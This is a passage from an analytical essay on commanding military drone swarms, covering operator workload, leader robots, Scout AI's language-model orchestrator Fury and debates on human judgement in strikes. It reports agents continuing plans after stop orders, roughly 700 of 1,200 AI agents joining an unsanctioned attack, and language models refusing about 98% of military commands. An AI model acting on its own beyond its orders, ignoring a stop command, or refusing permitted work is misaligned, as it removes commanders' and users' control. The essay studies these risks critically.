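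Communication failures also took away the commander's control. At times the positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date, which one commander described as "flying blind". On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of an older type began falling out of the sky soon after launch. Teammates urged the commander to recall them, but the display was not receiving their positions, and the commander could not recall them until the data came back. During an outage, the authority to recall a swarm is of little use unless the robots also have instructions for returning by themselves.

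*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports that when a swarm shrinks slightly, the operator's workload stays high for a while, as if carried over from the larger swarm. Large changes in swarm size, in either direction, seem to reset the workload. In battle, this effect might be worst for a commander who loses a few drones at a time.

### How much the study proves

Both commanders had helped build the system and worked on it since 2017. They usually spent three to eight hours a week using the headset and its software. Soldiers with a few days' training might do much worse, and two people are too few to show how much commanders differ.

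The workload measurements also had gaps. Visual workload probably matters most to someone watching a swarm, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and some shifts had no speech data. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which made their physical workload look higher than it was. The researchers did not score how well each mission went, so the study cannot show whether the commanders made worse decisions when overloaded.

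The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying, because the total of 103 for the whole shift on the visitors' day included simulated robots that joined later, and the 103 were not all in use at once. The commander deployed 74 different real robots while the visitors watched. The largest shift had two commanders, and the team deployed 110 of the 140 real and 50 simulated robots available. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says that the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, which is more than the number in either paper. Northrop Grumman reports that one user controlled 174 real robots in the same exercise, but this is the company's account of its own product.

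The single commander still relied on a team, whose members changed batteries, watched for accidents, looked after the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to revive neutralised drones. An army that copied this arrangement would need fewer drone pilots, but it would still need a ground crew that grew with the swarm.

When the two commanders shared the swarm on the last day, they divided the town between them. One said this lowered the workload, but the other found it higher because they had to talk more and work out who had caused what near the boundary. Another possible way to reduce the workload is to put robot leaders between the commander and the rest of the swarm, which the next section examines.

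Software could also choose which robots the commander looks at. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) had people watch a few robots and choose which one to help, then trained a program on those choices. With a larger fleet, the program picked the robot that the person would probably have chosen. Twelve people tried it in a simulated navigation task, and it helped them. In a military swarm, though, this would give software authority over an important decision, because a commander cannot correct a robot that the software never brings to their attention.

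### One operator and many drones in 2026

The Pentagon now wants software that works with vehicles from different makers. It launched its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026, and on 19 November it said it had advanced the programme. An orchestrator is software that turns a commander's order into tasks and assigns them to several robots. OFFSET's dispatcher did a simple version of this. Scout AI's Fury, covered in a later section, uses a language model to do it.

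According to the department's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a single operator assigns tasks to a mixed fleet and manages it, while the software coordinates the vehicles. The announcement does not specify whether the software may make the most important decisions, which are choosing a target, moving a vehicle to another task without asking, and sacrificing one vehicle to save the rest. The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends, so for now only its own statements support its claims of lower workload and faster responses.

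Ukrainian forces already use small swarms in combat. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, describes two systems that divide decisions differently between operator and drones. In Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, the operator chooses an area, identifies the targets and orders the strikes. The drones plan their own routes to the area and circle there, communicating with one another by radio, until the order comes. A National Guard drone operator who has used Pasika in battle told the magazine that it was very effective against massed Russian assaults, but nobody has published figures comparing it with the same number of ordinary drones.

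The other system comes from the company Swarmer. In its first reported success, in September 2025, one operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. The company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

Fink and Westlake (2026), writing in *NATO Drones* as developers of such systems, give a more cautious account. The operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage, while software helps work out which drone should continue the mission, based on its position, payload and chances of survival. The two accounts may describe the same thing, if the operator approves a target and the bombers then decide which of them strikes and when. But "automatically" could also mean that the operator cannot call off the attack once the bombers have started, and a commander would need to know which it is. Software that compares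 the drones' chances of survival also helps decide which drone to risk, the decision that was left unassigned in the village.

Fink and Westlake also claim that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This is a company figure, with no breakdown of how many missions used several drones under one operator. It would include missions in which the software steered a single drone, which are not evidence about span of control.

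Different conditions partly explain the gap between three drones in combat and more than a hundred at Fort Campbell. In OFFSET, printed codes and radio beacons represented the enemy, and the robots' network failed repeatedly even though no enemy was trying to jam it. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because it is hard to keep larger groups connected. If they are right, the radio link will limit how many drones a Ukrainian operator can control sooner than the operator's attention will.

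## Experiments in which robots lead other robots

A commander short of radio bandwidth or attention could direct a few robots and leave those to direct the rest. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, treats this as one of four ways to coordinate a swarm. The four differ in who makes which decisions, how much communication they need, and how well they survive the loss of a robot, although Scharre discusses losses only in general terms.

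### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Under *centralised control*, each robot reports to one planner, which may be a person or a program, and the planner gives each robot its task. The planner therefore holds almost every decision right. Scharre expects this to produce a good plan quickly, but the whole swarm's reports have to reach the planner and its orders have to get back. If the enemy shoots down one robot, the planner can give its task to another, but no robot will receive a new task if the enemy destroys the planner or jams its radio.

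*Hierarchical control* puts squad leaders between the commander and the other robots. The commander or a higher-level program decides what each squad should do, and the leader divides the work among its members. In a swarm of 250 robots in squads of ten, only the 25 leaders would need a link to the commander. Scharre still expects this to take a lot of bandwidth, because information has to travel up and instructions down. Losing a follower affects one squad, but if a squad loses its leader, the nine remaining robots have no direction until another replaces it.

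Robots can also make decisions among themselves, which Scharre calls *coordination by consensus*. For example, drones might hold an auction to decide which of them searches a building. Each drone bids its flying time to the building, and the lowest bid wins. Bids are short messages, so this works over a poor link. No single robot holds the decision right, and if the others detect that the winner has crashed, they can bid again.

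In *emergent coordination*, each robot reacts to its neighbours, as starlings do. *Designing for Doctrine* gives the example of Craig Reynolds's "boids", simulated birds that follow three steering rules covering collisions, velocity and staying close to the flock. Robots that coordinate by watching each other don't need a radio link that could be jammed. If one is lost, its neighbours close the gap. It is hard to tell who holds the decision rights, because whoever wrote the rules made most of the choices in advance, and Scharre admits that the group's actions may be hard to predict.

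He compares decentralised swarms to the paratroopers scattered over Normandy on D-Day. The drop wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but the Germans found the small groups very hard to counter. The comparison overstates what robots can do, since the paratroopers knew what the invasion was for and could work out what to do next.

Serhii Kupriienko of Swarmer, the Ukrainian company from the previous section, wants no leaders. In his definition, reported by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, every member of a swarm has all the information about the others and can decide independently. Scharre prefers a mixture, in which people might set the strategy, a central program assign areas, and the robots settle their own spacing. A swarm could also become less centralised when its radio link weakens. That would move authority to make decisions from the commander to the robots during the mission, so the commander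 would need to know when it had happened.

### A radiation clean-up with and without leaders

*Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (Varadharajan, Soma and colleagues, 2024) compared groups with and without leaders, using two kinds of small wheeled robot. Workers tolerated radiation but had only short-range sensors and could not make a map. Guides had a laser scanner, more cameras and a more powerful computer, so they could map an area and find their way back, but they were sensitive to radiation. The robots, which could communicate only with others nearby, had to find a radiation source at the edge of an arena and gather at least ten workers around it.

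The team tried three strategies:

- The *egalitarian* swarm had only workers. They explored by moving in a preferred direction and following any walls they met, and a worker that found the source became a beacon for others close by.
- In the *hierarchical* swarm, the workers waited at the start while the guides searched. A guide that found the source came back and led the workers there in single file.
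- In the *heterogeneous* swarm, guides and workers all searched at once. When a guide found the source, any worker that received the news tried to return to the start so that a guide could lead it.

The team ran 12,300 simulations in urban, maze and forest layouts, in square arenas from 15 to 120 metres across. It matched the main groups by cost and power use. A guide's parts cost $5,225 and a worker's $3,515. A guide also used nearly three times the power and ran for about 1.1 hours on a battery instead of 3.1. The team therefore counted one guide as three workers, which made a group of two guides and ten workers equivalent to 16 workers.

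The hierarchical group of 12 succeeded consistently in arenas of every size, while the egalitarian swarm needed 64 workers to do so in the largest arena. The swarm tended to succeed only when neighbouring robots were, on average, less than twice their sensing range apart. Giving 16 workers ten times as long helped in the urban layouts but not in the mazes or forests. Workers kept no record of where they had been and often went round in circles.

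In the largest arena, the cost fell from 64 to 16 in the team's own units, a reduction of 75%. The paper calls this a "400% cost reduction", but a cost cannot fall by more than 100%.

A formula in the paper explains much of the difference. If robots wander at random, the rate at which they reach the source is

λ = 2 × ρ × *s* × *v*

where ρ is the number of searching robots per square metre, *s* is how far each one can sense and *v* is its speed. The average wait for one robot to arrive is 1/λ. A hierarchical swarm needs only one guide to find the source, but in an egalitarian swarm ten workers must each find it, which takes 10/λ on average.

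For a budget of 64 units in the largest arena, the model predicts a mission time of 6,000 seconds with 64 workers and 533 seconds with 18 guides and ten workers, which is about 11 times faster. Needing one find instead of ten would make the search ten times faster, but having 18 searchers instead of 64 reduces that to less than three times faster. By this formula, the remaining factor of four has to come from guides sensing farther or moving faster. The formula ignores the trip home and back, and its predictions matched the hierarchical simulations less closely as the arenas grew. The simulations did confirm that extra guides shorten a mission, roughly in proportion to their number.

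The egalitarian swarm also had no robot that could make a map, so these results don't prove that leadership made the difference. Comparing the hierarchical and heterogeneous swarms is fairer, since both had two guides and ten workers. The heterogeneous swarm found the source sooner because more robots were looking, but many of its workers got stuck and never reached it, even with the guides' help. Making the workers wait for a guide was therefore useful in itself, at least for a task that needs ten robots in one place. A group that only had to find a target and report it might do better if all its robots searched.

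The team also tested real robots in a building's corridors, with a radio tag in place of the source. Two guides searched, one found the tag, and the team timed the delivery of groups of four and six workers. The results were in line with the simulations, but the groups were smaller than the group of ten that the task required.

### Guides that push from the edge

*Hierarchical Control of Smart Particle Swarms* (Varadharajan, Dyanatkar and Beltrame, 2022) tested another way of leading, in which worker robots kept a set distance from each other and backed away from any guide robot that came near. The guides spread out around the workers, pushed them into a shape such as a circle or a clover, and then moved the whole formation ten metres. Guides could also change four of the workers' settings, including their spacing and how close a guide had to come before they backed away.

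Most of these trials simulated 50 to 300 workers with 4 to 16 guides. In a separate test with 5,000 workers, a new setting took about 1.5 seconds to reach the whole swarm from four guides and under 3.5 seconds from one. A few leaders can pass on an instruction quickly if the links keep working. However, the guides moved to the next stage only when all of them were ready, so one that broke down on the way could hold up the rest unless they had a way to stop waiting for it.

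The 2022 paper distinguishes between hierarchies of information and hierarchies of ability, which it calls "intelligence hierarchies". In a hierarchy of information, the robots are identical, and those with more information about the mission lead. In a hierarchy of ability, the leaders have better sensors or computers. The difference matters most when a leader is destroyed. In a hierarchy of information, any robot can replace the leader if the leader passed on its information in time. The radiation clean-up mainly used a hierarchy of ability, and a worker could not have replaced a guide because workers had no means of using the guide's map.

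### Replacing a lost leader

A group first has to detect that its leader is gone. The leader commonly sends a short signal every second or so, and the others treat it as lost after several missed signals. But a jammed leader goes silent just as a destroyed one does. If a jammed leader regains contact after the group has replaced it, two robots may be giving orders. Designers can deal with this by numbering each leader's term and having the robots ignore any order with an older number.

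With a *fixed order*, the commander decides the succession before launch. The robots don't need to exchange messages to choose a new leader, and the commander knows which one comes next. But that robot may be damaged or at the wrong end of the village.

In an *election*, the robots choose a new leader when they need one. The simplest rule is that each broadcasts its serial number and the lowest wins. But if a radio failure splits eight robots into two groups of four, each group will elect its own leader. Requiring five votes out of eight prevents that, but then neither group can elect a leader. If only four robots survived a battle, they could never elect one unless somebody changed the rule.

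A group can also pick the robot with the greatest *fitness for the task* to lead, as the clean-up guides did. The guide that had found the source led the column, and a guide that had not found it stayed at the rear as a reserve. The leader chose a worker to follow it, that worker chose the next, and so on. A worker that lost sight of the robot in front turned on the spot until it saw that robot again.

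The paper's results do not include a run in which the leading guide failed, so nobody knows whether the reserve could have got the column moving again. This is a serious gap, because the guides were the robots most sensitive to radiation and they were leading the column toward it. "Fitness" also needs a definition, because in a military group the robot with the best map might have the least battery left.

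A lead robot is harder to replace when a commander has delegated authority to it. Suppose the village commander had allowed a lead robot to sacrifice up to three others, and the enemy destroyed the lead robot after it had sacrificed two. Its successor would need data showing whether the permission passed to it and that only one more loss was allowed. If it started again from three, the group could sacrifice five robots when the commander had allowed only three.

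### The V2U's coloured wings

Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly attack in a fixed order. According to The Straits Times, each drone has wings of a different colour, which determines its target. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may move ahead of its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

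Suppose five drones have five targets and the third loses sight of the second. It assumes that the second has crashed, and moves up to the second target. The fourth and fifth drones each move up one place too. Two drones then attack the second target and none attacks the fifth, although nothing was wrong with any of them except one drone's view. (The newspaper does not explain how the queue-jumping happens, so this is only one possibility.)

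The red drone has precedence but does not direct the others. Britain's Brimstone missile, which is more than 20 years old, has a similar arrangement. The first missile in a salvo attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on.

There is little evidence for the V2U's order of precedence, and the Straits Times gives no source for it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays an account by Serhii Flash, who reports on Russian drones on Telegram. In May 2025, he said, seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at cars and people in the market place. He said one of them had coloured markings that helped the drones recognise each other. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this as plausible but unconfirmed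 and does not mention an order of precedence.

CSIS reports that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and that when air defences hit one, the others take evasive action and regroup. V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system, so an operator could not have seen which drone was next in the queue or stopped one that acted out of turn.

Other developers want software to set or change the order in flight. Lorenz Meier, head of the American company Auterion, told The Economist that drones running its Nemyx software attack targets in priority order, and that another drone takes over if one is lost. *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports claims by the Russian state corporation Rostec about a group of up to ten Supercam drones. The developers say that an onboard neural network can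 decide the order of attack without the operator, and that it also picks the drone that will assess the damage. If so, a learned program would set the precedence, but the only evidence is the developers' word.

In 2021, another Russian manufacturer, Kronshtadt, began promoting drone swarms with "leadership transfer". In one, a large drone called Grom was to direct up to ten smaller ones. CSIS found no sign that anyone had fielded these swarms, so manufacturers' claims about them deserve caution.

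### What the leaders could decide

The guides in the two sets of experiments had narrow decision rights. They chose where to search, which route to take and when the workers should move. They did not decide what the mission was for or which losses were acceptable, and nobody tested them for authority over force. The reports about V2U and Nemyx do concern attacks, but they describe how drones share out targets. They do not describe a lead drone that decides whether the others may strike. A robot that can lead ten workers through a maze has given no evidence that it could make that decision well. (Whether it should hold rank is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

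The experiments also do not show how much a leader robot would help the human commander. Neither team measured an operator's workload, and in the corridor tests the operator just started the search from a laptop. Commanding 25 squad leaders might take less work than commanding 250 robots, but the commander might spend the time saved finding out what the leaders had told their squads.

### When leadership comes from training

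Programmers hand-coded the roles of the guides and workers. In their 2024 paper, Varadharajan and colleagues suggest studying groups in which a robot's role depends on its information, task and position. Training could produce such a group without anyone intending it.

Suppose that in several of the village robots' best training runs, the robot nearest the drainage channel happens to set off first and the others follow. By the end of training, the others may wait for that robot to move. Since all eight carry the same policy, whichever robot is nearest the channel will lead. Another robot may lead if the drone overhead leaves or if a different street is blocked. Nobody wrote a leader into the code, and the commander has not appointed one.

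An observer could not reliably tell which robot is leading by watching the group. The robot in front may be a follower, just as a worker could be in front when the guides pushed from the edge. Robots that turn together may all be reacting to the same enemy drone.

Engineers could learn more about which robots lead by interfering with one robot at a time in simulation. Suppose holding back robot 3 makes six others wait in 90 runs out of 100, while holding back robot 5 delays none. Robot 3 is then leading in that situation, wherever it appears on the map. The engineers would have to repeat the test with other streets blocked, with the radio down and after every update.

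It would be safer to keep leadership explicit. Training could help choose the best leader for a situation, while ordinary software would announce the choice, show it on the commander's display and let the commander overrule it. The clean-up column already had something like this, since each robot had a record of which robot it was following and which was following it. The display could still be wrong if the robots had learned to respond to some other robot's movements, so engineers would need to hold robots back in simulation and check whether the group was really following the announced leader.

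## Scout AI's Fury and orders issued by a language model

In February 2026 the Californian company Scout AI presented Fury, an orchestrator built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Fury turns a commander's sentence into a plan, then sends the other machines instructions in ordinary words. The guides in the radiation clean-up, by contrast, followed rules that programmers had written.

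*AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) describes a closed test in central California, based on a report in Wired. A person gave Fury a command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. Each smaller model sent commands to the software that drove or flew its machine. The ground vehicle reached its waypoint, released the drones and directed them toward an unarmed truck. One drone hit the truck and detonated an explosive charge.

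*An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives an example of the orders used: "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation".

### What outsiders have seen

Most of these details come from the company. Scout AI (2026) states that it filmed the demonstration on real hardware, "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating". New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes the video, in which drones destroy their target, and names Scout AI as its source. A video is reasonable evidence that a drone hit something, but it cannot show which program picked the truck, how large the models were or how many earlier attempts failed.

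In April a TechCrunch reporter toured Scout AI's training at a military base. The reporter's account, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*, describes people riding in all-terrain vehicles on hillside trails while the AI models trained. This is outside evidence that Scout AI trains its software on real vehicles, but it doesn't confirm the company's account of the strike.

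The accounts also differ on what the human did. According to Scout AI, Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval, and a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention, and Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* calls the mission "fully autonomous, end-to-end". All three could be true if the commander approved a plan at the start and then only watched. Neither Scout AI nor Jacobs mentions a separate approval for the strike.

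### From the order to the explosion

If Scout AI and Jacobs are describing the same mission, the decisions fell to people and machines as follows.

| Decision | Who or what made it | What happened to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a certain truck | The human commander | The original order |
| Choose the vehicles, sequence and timing | The planning model | Interpreted |
| Accept the plan | The human commander, according to Scout AI | Approved |
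| Work out how each vehicle does its part | The smaller model on that vehicle | Interpreted |
| Steer, climb or brake | Drive and flight-control software | Passed on as machine commands |
| Identify a vehicle as the target | A drone | Interpreted |
| Redirect the other vehicles | Fury | Interpreted again |
| Detonate the charge | Unclear; Jacobs mentions "computational clearance" | Unclear |
| Assess the damage | Fury | Reported to the commander |

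Jacobs does not say which program gave the clearance to detonate, and this matters most. It may have been ordinary software that checked that the drone was inside an approved area and that the commander had accepted the plan. In that case the commander kept the right to decide, and the software only tested the conditions. But if a language model judged that the vehicle matched the order and that the moment was right, the model had permission to use force.

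The accounts also differ on who gave the drones their orders. Jacobs says the ground vehicle directed them, whereas Scout AI says Fury assigns tasks to each vehicle. If Jacobs is right, losing the ground vehicle might leave the drones without a leader, as in the squads described earlier.

The commander approved the plan before any drone had found the truck, so the approval permitted a strike on whichever vehicle a drone later identified as the truck. Fury could also change the plan after the approval. Scout AI says that Fury redirects vehicles, adjusts their tasks and issues "updated intent" to keep them in line with the commander's objectives. "Updated intent" probably means new instructions for the same purpose, which would be control rather than command. However, Scout AI does not specify how large a change would require a second approval from the commander.

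### Interpreting "the blue truck"

A machine interprets an order when it has to choose between possible meanings, whereas a radio relay only passes on the coordinates it received. Even a short order can leave a lot to interpret. A distance of 500 metres east of the airfield, for example, could be measured from the airfield's centre or from its boundary. If the airfield is two kilometres long and runs east to west, the first point is still on the airfield and the second is a kilometre farther east, and there might be a blue truck at each.

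The drone then has to match the words to what its camera records. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a written instruction and produces commands for the robot. Developers train such a model on examples that pair written instructions with images and records of what a robot did. The match depends on these examples, because nobody writes a definition of "blue" or "truck".

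Researchers quoted in Defense One (2026) point out that a drone following waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas systems like Fury can. A person can still give a simple drone the wrong waypoint. With Fury, more of the interpretation moves from the person to the software, and the person may never find out that the instruction could be interpreted in more than one way.

Another risk of plain-language orders is that a condition can be lost when one machine rewrites them for the next. Suppose the commander adds "unless anyone is near it". The planning model has to include that condition in its order to the ground vehicle, which has to include it in its order to the drone. If each rewrite keeps the condition 98% of the time (an invented rate, as Scout AI has not published a real one), about 4% of missions go ahead without it. Sending the commander's original sentence with every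 new order would at least let the drone's software compare the two.

In the last step, Fury turns words into machine commands by reading a vehicle's technical documentation and writing commands in the structured format the vehicle accepts. This makes it easier to add a drone from another manufacturer, since nobody has to rewrite the drone's own software. The drone can reject a command in the wrong format, but a correctly formatted command to fly to the wrong truck will pass the same check.

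The Pentagon wants people to be able to command machines this way. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for the orchestrators discussed earlier. It asked for systems that people could direct "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Commanders could then state a constraint in ordinary words instead of finding it on a menu, as the OFFSET commanders had to. But a language model may turn the same sentence into different plans on different days, whereas a menu entry always started the same programmed tactic.

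### Who has the initiative

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that such systems change more than the way people give orders, because agents built on language models take over initiative and interpretation. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage.) An agent takes the initiative when it sends another sensor to look, accepts a less certain identification or decides whether to consult a person. It interprets when it works out what an order requires or what conflicting reports mean taken together.

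The effect is stronger because an agent also breaks a goal into smaller goals, reorders them as the situation changes, and keeps a memory that affects how it handles the next case. Davidovic imagines an agent that has stored a case in which a tree's shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle, and so accepts a less certain match the next time. In the truck mission, a drone with that memory might strike a truck that looks grey. An observer unaware of the earlier case could not easily tell whether the drone had made a mistake or acted on information the observer lacked.

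Davidovic starts from a requirement that governments broadly share. The draft text in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Governments disagree about what that means, so Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, somebody's judgement must be part of the explanation of why a strike happened as it did. The main explanations for a strike are the purpose of the operation and the information about possible targets. If agents process both, the person who approves the strike has done little to shape it. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

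Davidovic answers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement beforehand, when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent which keeps changing its plan can end up too far from anything the designers or the commander intended. Another is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She doubts that anyone could keep up without a second AI system, which would have to do some interpreting of its own.

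The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's report. The officer reports that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person faces trial mainly because of what the officer left out.

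Her examples involve combining intelligence from many sources. The truck strike was simpler because the commander already knew about the truck and named it in the order. The drone's attack can be traced to that order, so the demonstration passes her minimum test as long as only one truck fits the description.

The answer changes with a looser order. Davidovic imagines a commander telling the agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asking it to find out which. The agent might choose a truck because three cameras recorded a patch of blue that matched the hostage's clothes. If a commander told Fury to find and destroy the trucks supplying an enemy battery, the order would explain why drones attacked trucks, but the software's interpretation of the evidence would explain which trucks they attacked. Her argument is convincing for orders like that, but much less so for an order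 to hit a vehicle that a person has already found.

Davidovic also goes too far when she suggests that a language model would have to interpret even written rules about when to consult a person. Ordinary software can keep a warhead locked until someone presses a button, and no language model needs to interpret that rule. She recommends something similar, asking for parts of the orchestrator that a language model does not interpret. Such a lock would leave the decision to fire to a person, though it would do nothing about the missing alibi. The person would also need to see the drone's video and the original order, because a message that the target is "confirmed" only repeats the software's conclusion.

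### Human staffs interpret orders too

When a general orders a brigade to take a bridge, staff officers turn the order into tasks, intelligence officers decide which reports the general needs, and junior commanders adapt the tasks to what they find. The general does not choose each platoon's route. Mission command depends on this delegation. The police officer in Davidovic's analogy is also human, so the analogy shows that people can undermine a superior's judgement in much the same way.

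Fury's approval step resembles good staff work, because the commander sees how the planner interpreted the order and can correct it before anyone moves. If the plan shows the chosen truck on a map, the commander may notice that it is the wrong one. A language model could explain its interpretation faster than a tired captain, and perhaps more clearly.

But when a staff officer's judgement replaces the general's, a person is still making the judgement. Investigators can ask the officer why the alibi, or the report of civilians near the truck, never reached the general, and a court can punish the officer for hiding it. Fury can produce an explanation, but it cannot be held responsible for what it left out, and the people who can be held responsible may never have known about the report.

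Staff officers are also expected to notice what an order does not mention. A captain who sees children beside the truck will probably call the general, whatever the order said. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that moral reasoning requires people to imagine other courses of action and to understand the perspectives and suffering of others, and that current AI systems cannot do this. That is hard to prove, since a language model can list alternatives and describe how civilians might suffer. In practice, it is difficult to know whether a model would do so in the middle of a mission without being asked.

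Refusal is another difference. Defense One, citing a paper co-written by its interviewee Saltsman, reports that agents derived from the best-known language models rejected about 98% of commands from military commanders, which would make them unusable as an army's staff. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says the company retrains general models for mission planning and perception. Retraining that stops a model from refusing routine military orders might also make it less likely to refuse an unlawful one, so developers would have to test for both.

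Speed weakens the comparison further, because a general has time to reconsider while a human staff spends an hour planning. Annett and Giordano value human commanders partly because they can slow decisions down, and they fear that systems built for speed could react to one another faster than people can follow.

### When the result exceeds the order

Annett and Giordano define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody programmed or anticipated, and warn that it can exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". The warning is sound, but the label implies that unexpected behaviour is disobedient. The village decoys were also unexpected, and may have been what the commander would have wanted. According to New Atlas, one of Fury's selling points is that it can find a way around obstacles that its code does not cover.

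Whether a workaround exceeds the commander's intent depends on what it changes. Few commanders would object if the drone approached the truck from the north because of smoke. If the truck has driven into a village and the drone follows it there, it is still pursuing the target, but the risk to bystanders is no longer the one the commander accepted. A fixed boundary around the search area would stop the drone without software having to judge the commander's intent.

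New Atlas warns that the system could invent a plan with no basis in reality and keep carrying it out after the commander orders it to stop. A stop command should therefore reach the vehicles directly, without passing through the planning model.

Records can help people learn what went wrong. According to Flaherty, Scout AI stores engineers' spoken notes from field tests with the matching video and vehicle data. Orders in plain language are also easier to read than the numbers inside a neural network, so an investigator might see exactly where a condition disappeared. Annett and Giordano caution that tracing a decision to its data does not explain why it was morally right.

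Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, accepts that the United States needs to use AI in defence to stay competitive. But Horowitz worries about how difficult it is to verify that these models behave reliably and securely. Similar civilian models sometimes fail at much easier tasks, such as online shopping.

A simple calculation supports him. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one mission in 100, testers need about 300 missions in a row without a failure. The result would hold only for that version of the model, and for orders, targets and terrain like those in the tests. One successful strike on one truck is almost no evidence of reliability. Scout AI's chief technology officer, Collin Otis, says the company designed the software to operate under defined rules of engagement, but Jacobs reports no test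 of that. The company expects Fury to need at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy.

Tests of one vehicle at a time would also miss problems that arise between agents. During one test, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. The UNDEF document presents *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (August 2026) for the evaluation organisation METR.

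This shows that a large group of agents can act together on something nobody ordered, but not that drones under Fury would do the same. The OpenAI agents were attacking computer systems and had no vehicles, weapons or military commander. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 also cannot be used as a rate for a fleet, because agents that work together do not choose independently.

Fury's demonstration involved one ground vehicle and a few drones, which one person could plausibly watch. In a fleet of hundreds, most orders would pass between machines without anyone reading them. The commander would then need limits on the orders machines may give each other, perhaps enforced with digital signatures, as well as limits on each vehicle.

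## A casualty evacuation robot and delegation by commander's intent

Scout AI has not specified how far Fury may change a plan before the commander has to approve it again. In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital must report any change of route that adds more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle's abilities are also fictional, and Hepworth and colleagues present them as a guess at where the technology may go. They use the story to argue that armed forces should replace "meaningful human control" of autonomous machines with "meaningful human command".

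### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees what a system does and can intervene. The operator needs enough information and time to step in, but does not have to steer. Meaningful human command is an organisational relationship that follows the principles of mission command. The commander delegates authority through a statement of intent, and the machine acts on its own within that intent. It can also split its task and delegate the parts to other machines.

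Their main objection to control is that it needs a working radio link, so an enemy who jams the link ends the operator's oversight. A person who has to follow every action also slows the machine down, and speed is one of the reasons for using it.

They also reject the idea that autonomous machines leave nobody responsible, arguing that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decided to build, test and deploy the machine. In their account of meaningful human command, the military unit as a whole is accountable under its existing rules and doctrine. But a unit can be accountable in that sense while its members disagree about who gave permission for what, as could easily happen in the evacuation story.

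Meaningful human control and meaningful human command overlap. An operator exercising meaningful human control may leave the steering to the machine, and a commander exercising meaningful human command still receives reports and can change the order. The two differ most when the communications link fails. Meaningful human control then ends, because nobody can oversee the machine or intervene. Under meaningful human command the machine may carry on, and much depends on the quality of the original order.

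### The evacuation

In the story, an explosive drone hits an armoured vehicle and wounds a soldier nearby, who is unconscious and needs surgery. Headquarters refuses to send an aircraft because of surface-to-air threats, and carrying the soldier out would take others away from the battle. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle and gives it a spoken order. It offers three routes:

- The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily detect the vehicle and might fire on the rest of the unit.
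- The second runs partly under trees, with a moderate risk of detection, but debris often blocks it.
- The third is well hidden but steep and narrow, and could exhaust the vehicle's energy.

The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander "with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints back to the commander, as a soldier would.

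Suppose the trip should take an hour (the paper gives no duration), so 5% is three minutes. The track turns out to be dry, and the vehicle raises dust that could give it away. It slows down, which adds 2–3% to the trip (one to two minutes). The delay is within its limit, so it decides alone and sends a short message, and the commander agrees.

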